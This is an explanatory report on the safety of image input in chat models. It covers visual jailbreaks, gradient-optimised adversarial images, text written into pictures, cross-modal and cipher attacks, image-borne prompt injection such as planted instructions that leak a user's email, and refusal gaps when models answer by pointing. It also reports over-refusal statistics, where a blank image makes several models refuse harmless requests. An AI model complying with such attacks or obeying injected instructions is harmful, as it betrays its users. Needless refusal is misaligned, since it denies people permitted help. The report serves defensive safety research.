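# Safety risks of image understanding in chat models, and how providers handle free access

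## How a chat model reads an image

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. The best-known chat assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, now run on such models. A user can upload a photo of a grill that will not start, a screenshot or a scanned letter, and ask about it.

Image input reached the public in 2023. In July, Microsoft added it to Bing Chat using OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google's *Bard’s latest update* announced it for the chatbot Bard. On 25 September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) announced it for paying ChatGPT users. The model was GPT-4V, short for "GPT-4 with vision". This launch is the most useful starting point for a history of image safety because it came with a system card, a developer's published report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's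 *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) concentrates on what image input adds.

### From upload to answer

Software splits a typed question into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list) and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that the model has learned for it. The model processes the sequence of vectors and produces its answer one token at a time. A photo must also be converted into vectors before the model can process it.

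The service first shrinks any picture that is too large. *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers, gives a limit of 2,576 pixels on the long edge for recent Claude models and 1,568 for older ones. On an older model, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels shrinks to 1456 by 819. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible, so the model may get a less clear picture than the user sees. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the model the image file's metadata, which on a phone photo often includes the GPS position. A model that names the place in a photo is therefore working from the visible scene.

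Next, the software cuts the picture into square patches. Claude's patches are 28 pixels on a side, and those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are 32. For Claude, a picture of 1000 by 1000 pixels becomes a grid of 36 by 36, or 1,296 patches, with the last row and column extending partly past the picture's edge. Developers pay by the patch, and on Claude Opus 5.5 that picture costs about half a US cent.

A vision encoder, a network trained on captioned pictures, then turns the patches into vectors. A projection layer, a much smaller network, converts these into the format the language model uses for words. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes this pairing as the general pattern. Some models also reduce the number of vectors. Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896 by 896 image into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring vectors until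 256 remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Each output vector is a visual token, a list of numbers that stands for one patch or a small block of patches. In its summary of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL models, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes these vectors as entering the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", where an embedding is the vector for a word. The same layers then process the picture and the question together.

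Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of eight billion parameters that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it without the developer's service. Its projection layer packs each block of two by two patch vectors into one visual token (Qwen, 2025). Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Uncontrolled Variable* that an image of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 256 visual tokens and one of 1536 by 1536 takes up 2,304. Each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so the smaller image makes a grid of 16 by 16 tokens and the larger one a grid of 48 by 48. Tripling the side length therefore multiplies the number of tokens by nine. Zhang and colleagues had to repeat a filler sentence 110 times to take up about as much context as the larger image.

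Real systems are a little more complicated than this. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of its encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The order of training varies too. Qwen3-VL's team first trained only the projection layer, keeping the encoder and an existing language model frozen, then trained all the parts together. Qwen trained the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which also has a vision encoder, on image and text tokens together from an early stage. Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals*. The guides from Anthropic and OpenAI give patch sizes and prices but don't describe the underlying networks. The detailed account above is therefore based on open-weight models. Extending it to ChatGPT or Claude is an inference, though the patch arithmetic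 makes it a reasonable one.

### Why pixels give an attacker more room

Someone who wants to force a particular answer out of a model using text has to pick tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.5-9B has about 248,000 tokens, and none lies a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Images allow much finer changes. Each pixel consists of three brightness values for red, green and blue, each normally a whole number from 0 to 255. An image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 such values, and an attacker can shift every one of them by a few steps without changing much that a person would notice. These values are also discrete, but the steps are small enough for an attacker to treat them as continuous.

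Continuity matters because it makes searching easy. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute its gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a tiny change makes the desired answer more likely. The attacker moves all the values slightly that way, computes the gradient again, and repeats. In the notation of Malik and colleagues, the search for a chosen answer comes to this:

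$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x+\delta,\, p\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $p$ is the typed prompt, $y$ is the answer the attacker wants, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each successive token of $y$. The change to the image is $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far any single value may move. One limit used in the experiments is 8/255, or eight brightness steps. An attacker can't use gradient descent on text in the same way, because a small step away from one token does not land on another.

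Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that the text attacks of the day mostly failed against a safety-trained model, even when the researchers had made sure that a working attack existed. Altered images, however, easily made open vision-language models produce toxic text. The researchers guessed that text attacks would improve, and many now exist. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, list several that optimise a string of tokens before or after the request. Working attacks are therefore easier to find with images, but they can also be found with text.

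An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute gradients, and the providers of ChatGPT and Claude keep those private. To attack these models, they have to prepare the image on another model and hope that the effect carries over, or work by trial and error. A model's vulnerability also depends on its image encoder. When Malik and colleagues built models around encoders trained on attacked images, those models produced much less toxic text under attack. Randomly altering the image just before the model read it also helped a great deal, at least against an attacker who did not know about that step.

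Giving the model a fixed vocabulary for images would not rule out attacks that alter pixels. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked software that translates pictures into tokens from a finite list, and altered pixels still changed the tokens. Some image attacks need no mathematics. FigStep, one of the methods that Li and colleagues describe, puts a rephrased version of the request into the picture as writing.

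### Safety training, refusals and classifiers

After its first round of training, largely on internet data, a model can continue almost any text, including text that helps someone do harm. Developers then train it further. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback for GPT-4V, a method in which people judge the model's answers and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches a model to answer harmful requests harmlessly or to decline them, which is called a refusal.

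Chat models learn to refuse requests, and they can refuse too little or too much. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B plain harmful requests as typed text with no image, it gave a harmful answer to only 2% of them, a share called the attack success rate. The same model refused between 51% and 54% of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, which is called over-refusal. Text-only results like these serve as the text baseline, against which researchers can measure the effect of adding an image.

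A provider can add safety classifiers, which are separate models that check a chat model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its trained refusals but none of the provider's classifiers. A tester of a hosted service usually sees only the combined result of both. Zhang and colleagues separated the two for one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, by running it both through Amazon's cloud and on their own machines. The refusal rates differed by at most three points, so in that case the refusals came from the model itself.

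Images also get past the simplest filters, which search a prompt's text for suspicious wording and miss the same words in a screenshot. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it launched GPT-4V.

### Three kinds of risk

In a visual jailbreak, the user is the attacker. They supply an image they made or found, usually with some text, to get an answer that safety training should block, such as instructions for building a bomb. They don't need to disguise the image, because no one else is looking at it.

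In a prompt injection, a hostile third party plants instructions in something the model reads for an honest user, such as a web page, a document or a picture in an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Carlini and colleagues give the example of planted instructions that could make an email assistant leak its user's email. The attacker usually has to disguise the instructions. Refusals probably help less than they do against jailbreaks, because an instruction to forward a message does not look harmful. Carlini and colleagues expected the same altered images to work for both jailbreaks and injections, which differ in whose wishes they defeat.

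A model can do harm without being tricked. A user uploads a photo of a stranger and asks who it is, or a photo of a house and asks where it stands, and the model answers correctly. The harm comes from the ability itself, so a more capable model can do more of it. The wording of a request reveals little about the user's intent, since a tourist and a stalker would ask the same question. When OpenAI sampled prompts from early testers of GPT-4V in the summer of 2023, a fifth asked for a general explanation or description, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?". Solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, is another such ability, and OpenAI blocks users from submitting them.

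### When a risk counts as new

Li and colleagues argue that every added kind of input widens the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can get at a system. That is true, but the wider attack surface matters only if an image lets a user do something, such as get a forbidden answer, that would be impossible, harder or more expensive with text alone.

In 2023, OpenAI tested whether images provide "new vectors of attack for known problems". Its staff converted known text jailbreaks into screenshots. In tests on subjects such as self-harm and violence, they replaced words with pictures, such as a knife for the word "kill". This is the right design because it changes only the form of the request.

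Measuring what an image adds to a jailbreak requires a comparison with the same request typed to the same model. If the attack succeeds 40% of the time with the image and 38% with text alone, the image adds almost nothing. Prompt injection also works through text, since a web page can carry planted instructions in ordinary writing. An image adds something when it hides those instructions from the user or from a filter that reads only text. The image's contribution is clearer when a model works out where a photo was taken, because few people could describe a street corner in words well enough for anyone to find it.

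The effect of image input is harder to judge for expert knowledge. Users can type out many questions about chemistry or biology, and in 2023 OpenAI concluded that image input did not meaningfully alter GPT-4's capabilities in areas such as weapons development. But GPT-4 misidentified fentanyl from a picture of its chemical structure, so that conclusion is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

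## Why safety training on text only partly covers images

Most vision-language models get their refusals from a language model that was trained to decline harmful requests in text. Later training on images does not guarantee that the combined model will decline the same request when part of it arrives as an image. Safety researchers call this mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model's abilities extend to inputs and outputs that its safety training never covered. The gap varies widely between models, and some refuse more often when given an image.

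### Refusals follow readable words

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, separated the effect of a picture from the effect of the words around it. They tested ten open-weight models on 472 harmful requests, using every combination of eight image conditions and three kinds of question. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photo, a harmful picture, and harmful text that was typed, handwritten or shown on a poster. The question was either the harmful request in plain words, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral template that asked the model to list the steps of the activity in the image. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which of the roughly 11,300 answers per model were refusals.

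When the typed question was openly harmful, images had little effect on five of the ten models, which refused more than 90% of the time in every image condition. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, refused 97% of the time with no image and 98% with a harmful picture. Images raised refusal rates in some of the other models and lowered them in others. A harmful picture cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals from 91% to 77%, and in about half of the answers that changed from refusal to compliance, the model referred to the picture before complying. Adding any image to the question raised refusals by Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest of the ten, from 86% to between 88% and 99%.

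When a harmful picture came with the harmless question, nine of the ten models each refused less than 26% of the time. That is weak evidence of a safety gap, because a model should answer a harmless question that is unrelated to the harmful picture beside it. Li and colleagues count these refusals as over-refusals.

The neutral template is a better test because the harm is then only in the image. Models refused 62% to 100% of the images containing harmful text and 10% to 93% of the harmful pictures. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89% of the text images and 58% of the pictures, while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 62% and 10%. Refusal seems to depend heavily on text that the model can read, even when that text is inside an image. But four of the models also refused about nine in ten of the harmful pictures, so the gap isn't universal. A picture may also convey an intention less clearly than a sentence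 does; tax fraud, for example, is much harder to show in a photo than a bomb is.

The researchers then looked for the parts of each network that produce refusals. In this study, a neuron is a single number that the network computes at one of its layers. The researchers listed neurons whose values differed between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They overwrote each candidate with its average value on harmless requests, to mimic a safe input, and measured how much this lowered the probability of a refusal's opening word. They kept a candidate only if the drop was clearly larger than the drops from 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when one is disabled, the researchers disabled all the neurons they had found and searched again, for three rounds in all.

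For typed requests, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. Silencing them lowered refusal of openly harmful requests by 43 points on average. When they repeated the search with harmful pictures, they found between zero and nine, and silencing those changed refusal of openly harmful requests by about one point. Silencing the text neurons also lowered refusal of harmful pictures under the neutral template, by 20 points on average. The models seem to reuse much of their text machinery for pictures and to lack an equally compact set of neurons for visual harm. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B also fit this pattern, even though their developers released them as natively multimodal, so adding an image encoder to a finished language model can't be the whole explanation.

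The results behind these averages vary widely between models. Silencing the text neurons cut refusals of openly harmful requests by 87 points on Qwen3-VL-2B but by only 8 on Qwen3.5-9B. On some models it mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", and the model still declined in other words. Li and colleagues also report that about 5 directions in the model's internal state capture text safety, against at least 50 for visual safety. This is less convincing than it sounds, because removing 50 random directions from Qwen2.5-VL already lowered refusal by 25 points, compared with 53 for the 50 visual ones. The study also covers only the language part of each network, and only requests that the models mostly refuse in text.

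### How an added image shifts the internal state

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why images sometimes weaken refusals. They mostly kept the harmful request in the typed text and added an image, because when the harmful content is only in the image, it is unclear whether the model understood it. The effect can be large on older models. Adding a blank image to harmful requests raised the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, by 28 points.

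An earlier explanation held that the image makes a harmful request look harmless in the model's internal state. Wei and colleagues propose instead that the internal state still marks the request as harmful but no longer triggers a refusal.

At every layer, the model computes a vector for each token. The vector at the last token of the prompt matters most here, because the model derives the first word of its answer from it. Write $h(I,T)$ for this vector when the prompt contains image $I$ and text $T$, and $h(\varnothing,T)$ for the same text with the image removed. The researchers averaged the vector over harmful requests that the model refused, which gives $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and over harmful requests that it answered, which gives $\mu_{\text{jail}}$. The arrow from the first average to the second, scaled to length one, is the jailbreak direction $d$. Its reverse is a refusal direction.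 Projecting the change that the image causes onto $d$ gives a single number, $s$:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}}-\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jail}}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert}, \qquad s = \bigl(h(I,T)-h(\varnothing,T)\bigr)\cdot d$$

If $s$ is positive, the image has moved the state towards answering, and if it is negative, towards refusing. Suppose that the state had only two dimensions, that $d$ pointed along the first, and that the image moved the state by (3, 4). Then $s$ is 3, and the 4 is whatever else the image contributed, such as what it depicts. The correction subtracts only the part along $d$, and only when that part is a large enough share of the whole shift:

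$$\hat h = h(I,T) - s\,d \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{s}{\lVert h(I,T)-h(\varnothing,T)\rVert} > 0.2$$

In the example, the ratio is 3/5, so the correction applies and leaves a shift of (0, 4). For harmless requests the ratio usually stays below 0.1, and the model runs unchanged.

The size of $s$ also helps explain why some pictures work better than others. When the researchers covered harmful pictures with noise and then reduced it in steps, both $s$ and the attack success rate rose as more of the picture became visible. Pictures that matched the typed request more closely also had a larger effect.

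Fifty answered and fifty refused requests were enough to estimate $d$. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correction lowered the attack success rate on HADES, a set of harmful requests with matching pictures, from 85% to 12%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 84%. Adding a push along $d$ turned between 68% and 80% of refused requests into answered ones, compared with at most 1.6% for a random push. These interventions are the best evidence in the study, because the text and the image stay the same and only the internal state changes. The correction lowered the model's score on a general test of visual questions from 32.1 to 31.6 and left two other scores unchanged. An attacker who knew the defence in full and optimised part of the image against it had a 14% success rate on 100 requests, compared with 12% for one who ignored it.

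The evidence that the model still detects the harm is weaker. The researchers found that harmful answers often contain safety warnings, but they counted these by keyword. Their list includes "it is essential to", which in their printed sample answer introduces advice on covering one's tracks rather than a warning. They also found that the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests stay far apart. But the two groups of requests came from different datasets, so differences in style could account for some of the distance.

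The correction is weaker when the harmful content is only in the image. On that version of HADES, it reduced the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 67% to 35%. It also needs access to the model's internal state, so only a provider or someone running open weights can apply it, and it does not defend against jailbreaks in text alone. Newer models have little room for improvement from it. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2% to 7% of harmful requests with matching images before the correction, and 1% to 3% after it.

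### Pointing instead of answering in words

Refusals can also fail to carry over when the form of the output changes. Many vision-language models can mark a point in a picture or draw a box around something, a skill called visual grounding. They output coordinates, which a program that clicks buttons or a robot that picks up objects can act on directly.

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair used the same image and question, but one called for an answer in words and the other for a point or a box. In one example, a model refused to say in words which object to place on a fast conveyor belt so that it rolls off and injures someone nearby, but returned a box when the request called for one.

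The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused, in percent, first for answers in words and then for pointing.

| Model | Direct harm | Social bias | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 → 74 | 89 → 41 | 86 → 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 → 8 | 73 → 5 | 27 → 4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 45 → 2 | 42 → 22 | 40 → 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78 → 10 | 89 → 15 | 46 → 5 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 41 → 4 | 86 → 1 | 20 → 3 |
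| Average | 63 → 19 | 76 → 17 | 44 → 13 |

Every model refused less often when pointing, with an average gap of 31 to 59 percentage points depending on the type of harm. The large total number of pairs is a little misleading because 14,578 of them test social bias, with questions such as which group of people in a picture uses drugs, while the other two types have only 659 and 164. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on the social-bias requests this reasoning favoured refusal 65% of the time, yet the model marked a target in more than 99% of cases.

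A request for coordinates may leave a model no room to decline, so the researchers added a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. It told the models to refuse dangerous requests and allowed dummy coordinates as a refusal. With this prompt, Claude's refusal rate on physical safety rose from 40% to 73% when it answered by pointing, compared with 88% when it answered in words. Qwen3-VL-8B's pointing refusal rate on social bias fell from 15% to 12%. The format may therefore explain much of Claude's gap between pointing and words, but little of Qwen's. One weakness of the study is that Gemini 3.5 Flash helped write the requests, judged all the answers and was also one of the five models tested. However, the gap is so large and consistent that judging errors are unlikely to be the cause.

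Training on refusals, mostly of pointing requests, closed most of the gap. Shayegani and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 refusals, 1,400 harmless requests that it should answer, and 1,548 ordinary pointing exercises. Its pointing refusals rose from 10% to 97% on direct harm and from 15% to 93% on social bias. They also rose from 5% to 69% on physical safety, which the training data did not cover. The team trained two models, each with two styles of refusal, and pointing refusals rose by 77 to 95 percentage points on direct harm and social bias and by 64 to 85 on physical safety. The models pointed about as accurately as before, but there was some over-refusal. On a separate set of harmless requests, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals rose from 15% to 25%.

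A variant of this training shows that refusals can depend on the form in which a model learned them. The team removed all the safety examples in pointing form and kept twenty refusals in words. Refusals in words still rose on two of the three types of harm, but pointing refusals fell to between 0% and 3%, lower than before any training. The training mixture still included 1,548 pointing exercises with real answers, which probably contributed to the fall. When the team instead kept only the safety examples in pointing form, refusals rose in both forms.

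Before the fine-tuning, the models represented harmful pointing requests much like harmless text prompts, and the fine-tuning moved those representations towards those of harmful prompts. This seems to fit the older explanation, in which the model's internal state fails to mark a request as harmful, better than the one Wei and colleagues prefer. Both explanations may be right, for different kinds of request.

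### When a blank image makes a model stricter

On several commercial models, Zhang and colleagues found that an image has the opposite effect. They sent each of 100 requests twice with the same text, once alone and once with a blank white image attached. They used the same image file every time, so it carried no information about any particular request. For the statistical test, they used only the requests whose outcome changed between the two versions, and compared the number that changed towards refusal with the number that changed away from it. They ran both versions in the same batch because the hosted models vary a little from run to run, even with randomness set to zero.

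Most of the requests came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound harmful, on subjects such as privacy, self-harm and violence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them with text alone and 63% with the blank image attached. The refusal rate rose from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 16% to 13%, a difference well within chance. The image mostly didn't increase refusals of plainly neutral requests. Claude refused 2% of those with or without it, although Flash-Lite's rate rose from 1% to 14%.

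The first hundred OR-Bench requests covered only deception and harassment, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 requests from all ten OR-Bench categories. The rises were as large or larger, at 52 points for Claude, 36 for GPT-4o mini and 35 for Flash-Lite.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. A line drawing of a rabbit raised Claude's refusals almost as much as the blank image did. Longer input did not explain the increase on Qwen3-VL-8B, where padding the text to match the largest image's token count left refusals at the text baseline of 54%, while the image raised them to 86%. Images raised refusals by 23 to 54 points, and telling the models to disregard the image lowered them by only 6 to 12 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the blank image alone had no effect on refusals, but adding that instruction raised them to 47%. A system prompt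 that mentioned an attached file also raised this model's refusals, even when there was no file.

A provider could defend some extra caution with images if people attach them more often to risky requests than to harmless ones, which the study can't test. But that caution should not depend on the colour of a blank image, and Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size.

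The caution did stop some harmful answers. On a matching set of harmful requests, the blank image lowered the attack success rate by 18 percentage points on Claude, 6 on Flash-Lite and 5 on GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o mini drop amounts to five requests and could be chance. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was one point.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare harmful requests are. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful. The blank image pays for itself only if one harmful answer is at least $k$ times as bad as one needless refusal, where

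$$k = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{rise in needless refusals}}{\text{fall in harmful answers}}$$

If one request in a hundred is harmful, Claude's figures give $k$ = 99 × 51/18, or about 280. This is too high for ordinary traffic, because most harmless requests are far from borderline and Claude's refusals of neutral requests did not change.

Needless refusals of visual questions can also come from a provider's instructions. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three open-weight models to decline whenever an answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. The models then declined some visual questions they had previously answered. Corrupting the picture changed the score of the first word of these refusals, so the picture was still influencing the output, though this doesn't prove that the models had computed the right answer. Suppressing the internal direction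 associated with refusal did bring answers back.

### Opposite effects on different models

The table collects Zhang and colleagues' results for nine models. Each cell gives the percentage for text alone, then the percentage with the blank image.

| Model | Harmless but sensitive requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
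| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| Pixtral-12B | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

Images weakened safety in the last two rows, and the LLaVA result agrees with what Wei and colleagues found on the same model. In the first three rows, the image made the models stricter. Qwen3-VL-8B also became much more cautious, although it had almost no harmful answers left to prevent. On the remaining three models, any effect is too small to tell from chance.

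Pixtral and LLaVA, which already answered many harmful requests without an image, are only two cases, so they are weak evidence that an image makes weakly trained models refuse less and well-trained ones refuse more. The blank image's effect also does not grow steadily as models improve. It raised refusals of the sensitive questions by 8, 1 and 28 points in three successive generations of Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues chose the newest of these, Qwen3-VL-8B, for closer study because it showed the largest effect of five open-weight models, but the effect did recur in three separate runs. They did not test ordinary photographs, and they could not examine the internals of the four hosted models, none of which is now its developer's newest.

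The blank image's effect can even change direction within a single model. The team gave Qwen3-VL-8B another 100 harmful requests, written in four ways, and attached the blank image to each. The image lowered the attack success rate from 17% to 7% for requests in plain wording and from 52% to 40% for those in set theory notation. For requests in formal logic, the change was within the range expected by chance. For requests written as program code, the rate rose from 63% to 73%, though this difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

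## How often images get harmful requests answered

The blank images in Zhang and colleagues' tests carried no message, but someone attempting a visual jailbreak chooses an image for its effect. How often this works depends heavily on the attack and the model. In a January 2026 comparison, the same set of attacks drew harmful answers about 1% of the time from GPT-5.2 and 58% of the time from ByteDance's Doubao 1.8.

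### Families of visual jailbreak

The simplest method is to write the harmful request in the image and type something harmless next to it. *JailbreakZoo* (2024), an early survey of jailbreaks, counts this among the three main strategies against vision-language models, and *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) also includes it. The method is probably much less effective now, since the open-weight models that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested refused most such images.

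Another family of attacks makes small computed changes to an image's pixel values. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two kinds of stand-in for attackers who lack the target model's parameters, either a complete vision-language model or just the encoders. Open-weight models are probably the most exposed, because attackers already have their parameters and don't need a stand-in.

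In the last family, neither the picture nor the text is harmful alone. For example, a user may send a photo of two cleaning products and ask what happens when someone mixes them. Together they may amount to a request for how to make a toxic gas. A filter that checks the picture and the text separately will miss this, so the model has to work out the combined meaning before it can decline. The user may also mean no harm, in which case a warning is a better answer than a refusal.

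*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) reports that harmful requests written in a visual cipher succeeded 40.9% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text cipher. The larger evaluations below have no matched text baseline, so they measure how often a model fails when there is an image, but not how much the image contributed.

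### Five models and 12,990 prompts

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest of these evaluations. The team, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested those four models and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast on images with text. All five have since had successors, so the scores reflect late 2025 more than the models people use now.

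The first batch consisted of 4,852 harmful prompts with no jailbreak added. They came from four public benchmarks:

- MemeSafetyBench (390 prompts) uses internet memes, where the harm often depends on cultural context.
- MIS (510) shows several images at once, and the danger appears only when the model considers them together.
- USB-SafeBench (3,785, from its "hard" portion) covers a long list of harm types.
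- SIUO (167) pairs harmless images with harmless text that can together lead to an unsafe answer.

The team sent each prompt unchanged, with no added safety instructions. Alibaba's open-weight safety classifier Qwen3Guard labelled every answer safe or unsafe. Refusals and harmless answers both counted as safe. The table gives the percentage of answers labelled safe.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL | Grok 4.1 Fast | Doubao 1.8 |
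|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemeSafetyBench | 88.69 | 72.87 | 80.73 | 55.38 | 60.51 |
| MIS | 90.20 | 80.16 | 74.51 | 65.10 | 67.06 |
| USB-SafeBench | 92.66 | 82.01 | 79.88 | 63.95 | 65.98 |
| SIUO | 97.01 | 95.06 | 98.17 | 87.43 | 94.61 |
| Average | 92.14 | 82.53 | 83.32 | 67.97 | 72.04 |

Even without a jailbreak, GPT-5.2 gave an unsafe answer to about one prompt in thirteen and Grok to about one in three. Four of the five models did worst on memes. The average gives each benchmark the same weight, although USB-SafeBench supplies 78% of the prompts. Weighting every prompt equally would put Gemini 3 Pro (81.5%) slightly ahead of Qwen3-VL (80.0%), so the order of those two means little. GPT-5.2 leads by a wide margin under either weighting.

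The second batch contained 8,138 jailbreak prompts from three public collections. VLJailbreakBench (2,738 prompts, again the "hard" portion) contains pairs of images and text that other AI models created and refined over several rounds. JailbreakV-28K (360) transfers known text jailbreaks to prompts with images. MM-SafetyBench (5,040), from 2023, uses pictures that help draw out an unsafe answer.

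| Attack collection | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL | Grok 4.1 Fast | Doubao 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLJailbreakBench | 98.54 | 61.61 | 60.57 | 45.65 | 41.72 |
| JailbreakV-28K | 98.33 | 74.32 | 86.17 | 76.04 | 55.56 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 94.84 | 90.38 | 89.94 | 85.32 | 78.75 |
| Average | 97.24 | 75.44 | 78.89 | 69.00 | 58.68 |

(Ma and colleagues print 68.34 as Grok's average, but its three scores average 69.00. The ranking is the same.)

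On images, at most three models degraded substantially under attack, although the report's abstract describes all of them as doing so. Doubao's average was 13 points lower under attack than in the first batch, Gemini's was 7 lower and Qwen's 4 lower, while Grok's was about a point higher and GPT-5.2's was 5 higher. GPT-5.2's increase doesn't show that jailbreaks make it safer, because the two batches contain different requests, and a blatant request inside a well-known jailbreak may be easier to recognise than a nasty meme. Developers can also train their models on public attack collections or similar attacks.

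Results also depend heavily on which test collection is used. The best and worst models are 16 points apart on MM-SafetyBench and 57 points apart on VLJailbreakBench. A buyer who saw only the results from MM-SafetyBench, the older test, would think Gemini 3 Pro is nearly as safe as GPT-5.2.

### Why the text and image scores don't compare

Ma and colleagues also attacked the same five models with text alone, and the results look far worse. GPT-5.2's safe rate was 54.26% under text attacks and 97.24% under image attacks. Doubao's was 31.43% under text attacks and 58.68% under image attacks. These figures don't by themselves show that images are the safer channel.

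However, the image and text tests used different kinds of attack. Every model received the same ready-made image prompts, whatever its particular weaknesses. For the text test, the team applied 30 jailbreak methods to each of 100 harmful requests. Some of those methods adapt, using the model's answers to decide what to send next over several turns. Adaptive methods remained effective against all the models, while fixed templates had limited success. Ma and colleagues left out image attacks that adapt by querying the model, because generating the images takes a very long time and the results are unstable. That's reasonable given the time involved, but the image scores therefore exclude the kind of attack that was most effective in text.

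The text test also included a much stricter measure, which counted a model as defending against a request only if all 30 methods failed. By that measure, GPT-5.2 defended against 6% of the requests, Grok against 4%, Gemini against 2%, and Qwen3-VL and Doubao against none. The image test had no equivalent measure.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless suggest that GPT-5.2's image scores make it reasonable to expect strong safety against adaptive image attacks as well. Their own text results are a reason to doubt this, because a high score on a fixed set of forbidden requests was a poor guide to how the model handled repeated attempts. GPT-5.2 had a safe rate of 96.67% on StrongREJECT, the fixed set, but complied at least once on 94 of the 100 requests in the attack test.

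### OpenAI's image-input scores

OpenAI's own test, introduced with ChatGPT agent in 2025, gives a model disallowed requests that combine text and an image and measures the share of answers that a grader classes as safe. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra generally scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its decline on hate content was not statistically significant. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna scored about the same as their predecessors, except for a significant improvement on erotic content.

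Astra had little room to improve. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported scores of 97.5% to 99.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the four categories. The next table compares these with the scores of an older model and of the two versions that OpenAI released in August for everyday use in ChatGPT. Those scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the July card.

| Category | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
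|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.8 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| Extremism | 98.7 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 93.0 |
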